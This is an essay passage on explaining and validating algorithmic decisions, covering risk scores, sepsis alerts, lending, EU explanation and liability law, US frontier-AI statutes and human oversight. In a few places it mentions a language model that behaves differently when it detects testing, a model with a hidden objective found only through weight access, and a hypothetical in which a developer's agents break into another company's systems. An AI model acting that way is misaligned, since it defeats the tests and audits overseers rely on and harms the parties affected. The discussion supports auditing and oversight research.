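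Predictions that a rare event will happen are usually wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains why for violent crime before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a high-risk label is among people who will be arrested for violence than among those who will not. Multiplying the odds before the label by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 5 per cent of defendants will be arrested for violence, the odds are 1 to 19. A ratio of 2, about what ProPublica found for the general COMPAS score, raises the chance only to around 10 per cent. For the label to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be 19. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves people in the same order.

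The other difficulty is that tests contain few examples of rare failures. If a system makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hospital network that runs the system a million times a year could then have 3,000 dangerous mistakes a year.

Conditions also change after a test. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Since the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, using the model could make it look more accurate. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The problem is harder with a language model that detects when it is being tested, because its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

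These limits are reasons to keep testing after deployment and to combine tests with other evidence. Looking inside a model may reveal a rare failure that no test triggered, but the research on circuits and feature attributions showed that finding nothing is weak evidence that no such failure exists.

### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics of explainable AI think testing should largely replace explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin and lithium helped patients, so they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they have long used lithium to treat bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. London argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients, and that developers should instead prove that a system works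 for a specific task.

Afroogh and colleagues extend the comparison to AI in general. Patients take prescription drugs without understanding them because they trust certified doctors and pharmacists. In the same way, experts could test AI systems under agreed protocols, certify their performance and keep records of later mistakes. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a psychological confidence that explanations can create whether or not a system deserves it, while reliance should rest on consistent performance. The paper still supports research on models' internals, as a tool for developers and a branch of science.

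Drugs are a good comparison for a sepsis model because a later diagnosis shows whether the prediction was right. They are a poor comparison for a sentencing tool because no later event can show that a sentence was just, even if the tool predicts rearrest well. Even for the sepsis model, the comparison is limited, since a drug has the same chemical composition in every hospital, while the model learns from local records and performs differently from place to place.

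Lending falls in between. Repayment is a clear outcome, but a lender never observes it for people it refuses. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject. If many of them repaid, it would have direct evidence that the model was rejecting good customers. The test would cost money because some would default, but without it the lender can only say that its model is accurate about the people it accepts.

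The most serious objection is that people are owed reasons when someone exercises power over them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need it to speak up for their own interests. They have to know how decisions work to plan for them and to protest against mistakes. A patient mainly wants the sepsis model to be right, but a defendant also wants to know what the court holds against them, and cannot learn that from an accuracy figure of 95 per cent.

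The lender owes the refused applicant a justification for counting two bank accounts against people. Neither validation nor a complete account of the model's calculation, such as the lender's nine published numbers, provides one, so neither can answer this objection. If the lender has evidence that the rule predicts repayment, it can present that evidence for others to dispute. If its only justification is a pattern in old records, the objection is to the lender's policy, and a better explanation of the model would not remove it.

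### Contesting a decision

Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and get it changed. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, argues that contestability can partly substitute for transparency, since a person can show that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how a system reached it. Some courts have let judges see COMPAS scores but have not let defendants cross-examine the system as they could a human witness. Walmsley considers this lack of cross-examination as troubling as the secrecy of the formula.

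The refused loan applicant could challenge the decision without an explanation of the model. The applicant could correct the record if the lender had listed two accounts when there was only one, or supply evidence that the model never considered, such as ten years of rent paid on time. The applicant could also ask the lender to prove that people with two accounts repay less often. These challenges can work only if someone at the lender has a duty to answer them and the authority to reverse the refusal.

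Walmsley also suggests building challenges into the technology. A developer could treat a successful challenge as an error signal and retrain the model on it, much as a music service adjusts its recommendations when a listener dislikes a song. Walmsley recognises that this would not work easily in courts, where nearly every defendant has a reason to call a score too high. Better signals would include how often parole boards override the tool, or how often borrowers repay despite an unfavourable prediction.

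Appeals alone correct few mistakes, because most people do not appeal. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal and half of those succeed, 95 mistakes remain. The people who appeal are also likely to have more time, money and confidence than the rest. After each successful appeal, an organisation can correct more mistakes by re-examining the system's other refusals on similar facts.

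### What auditors need to see

To test a system's outcomes, auditors need a record of what it produced for real people, what later happened to them, and which groups they belonged to. The Michigan researchers had this because the sepsis scores were already in the hospital's records. ProPublica had to match names and birth dates across databases, and it found errors in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400 cases. If a regulator required agencies to keep linked records, such audits would be cheaper and more reliable.

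Auditors also need to know which system produced a decision. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision may involve a model from one company, data from another and business rules from a third. Companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a result. A provider may also replace the model within months. The organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision may then lack the evidence to reconstruct it.

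Such records would let an auditor run paired tests on the same version of a model. These tests may be enough to prove discrimination or to show that a supplier's update caused a mistake, even though the records would not explain why the model gave one score rather than another.

Access to weights and training data matters more when auditors look for behaviour that ordinary use would rarely trigger. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that submitting inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently and test whether further training would bring it out. The experiment with a hidden objective supports this argument, since only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective.

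Auditors also need independence. A developer keeps much of the power that a review should check if it chooses the reviewer, controls the evidence and can veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's October review. A law can give auditors a right of access and a duty of confidentiality, which would protect trade secrets without letting the developer decide what counts as one.

### European law on explanations and defects

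European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit as insufficient.

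The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how much changes to her personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

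Under this ruling, the lender could not comply by sending the refused applicant the nine numbers, but it probably could by saying that having one account instead of two would have changed the result. The lender can find this out by running the model with one account, even if the model is too complex for anyone to interpret. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that misdescribes the decision.

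The ruling lets people check whether a company used correct data and see what would have helped them, but the company can comply without showing that its criteria are sensible.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that an organisation based on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, this right also covers decisions in which a person had a real part.

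Under the Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not name Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so it would have little effect until the definition applies. For now, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the right that the Court interpreted.

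The new Product Liability Directive comes closest to separating liability from explanation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Someone hurt by faulty diagnostic software could rarely prove this from the outside, so the directive changes the rules of evidence in several ways:

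- **Disclosure.** If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules that guard against this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
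- **Presumed cause.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption, but the burden of explaining the system falls on the side that built it. If the developer can't explain why its software missed a tumour, it may lose the case.

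A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. The opacity of a model may not be enough to support this defence, because the test is whether the defect was discoverable, and ordinary outcome testing may reveal a defect that nobody can explain. If one hospital had found that a sepsis model missed most cases, the vendor would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

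The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The refused loan applicant would therefore have to rely on consumer, data protection or equality law instead.

### Duties on frontier developers in three US states

Three US states, including California and New York, have put duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first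 violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

A developer can meet the reporting duties before it understands what happened. If its agents break into another company's systems, it can report the break-in to the state within three days, even if it takes months to find out why they did it. Regulators can then warn other companies or ask for more information. An early warning system should work this way, because developers who had to explain an incident fully before reporting it might never report it.

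The published frameworks are weaker evidence, because a developer can write one that sets a low standard and then follow it. Auditors who check only for compliance would then certify that the developer had kept its promises, without establishing that its models were safe. The laws also mainly address catastrophic harm, and they do little for someone who loses a job or a loan because of an ordinary mistake.

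### Human oversight and misplaced blame

Lawmakers often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and European data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in many automated decisions. Walmsley describes human review as one way to make an opaque system contestable.

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because the promise of oversight seems to deal with the risk. The experiments on clinicians and used-car buyers support the first point, since many participants followed wrong advice even when they had a chance to notice the problem.

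A short calculation shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is wrong with probability e. A reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong decisions and a share s of its right ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. Used-car buyers who saw no explanation received advice that was wrong a quarter of the time, so they needed to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. They were only 1.3 times as likely, rejecting 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice and 30.1 per cent of the right advice.

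Trained reviewers with more time and better information could do much better than this. They may also know something that is missing from the system's data, such as why an applicant's income fell last year. But an organisation should have to show that its reviewers do better, by testing them together with the system on cases with known answers.

Human oversight can also direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions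 where automation had left them with little practice. Much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' mistakes.

Walmsley sees an advantage in human review because the reviewer would bear responsibility for the decision even when nobody understands the system. Elish's argument suggests that this is fair only if the reviewer has real control. A loan officer who has two minutes for each case and whose manager questions every override does not have that control. In that situation, the people who chose the system, set the workload and decided how to measure the officer's performance should answer for the result.

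Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision at hand and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and reject it.

### Restricting or refusing deployment

An organisation can also decide not to use a system. Walmsley mentions proposals to keep opaque systems out of decisions with serious moral or social consequences, or to let people opt out of them. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the ban applies even if the developer can explain the model well.

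Banning every system that engineers cannot explain would go too far. It would exclude the second sepsis model, which outperformed its simpler predecessor in every hospital Wong and colleagues studied. It would also leave decisions to people whose reasoning is also opaque and who may make more mistakes.

Poor understanding of how a system works becomes a strong reason to refuse to use it when the organisation also cannot measure the system's mistakes, cannot reverse them and has no effective way for people to appeal. A wrong film recommendation does little harm and the viewer will notice it, but a prediction that keeps someone in jail may do great harm, and nobody will find out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released.

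The organisation should also compare the system with simpler options. Walmsley cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's finding that COMPAS predicted rearrest no better than people without training. Rudin's three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A court has little reason to accept a secret system if a rule it can read is just as accurate.

Refusal to use a model can be temporary or partial. A hospital could record a new model's predictions without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what happens to the patients. If the results are good, it could begin using the model in one ward and set in advance the error rate at which it would switch the model off.

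This is much easier to do before people depend on a system. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal study would have run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.
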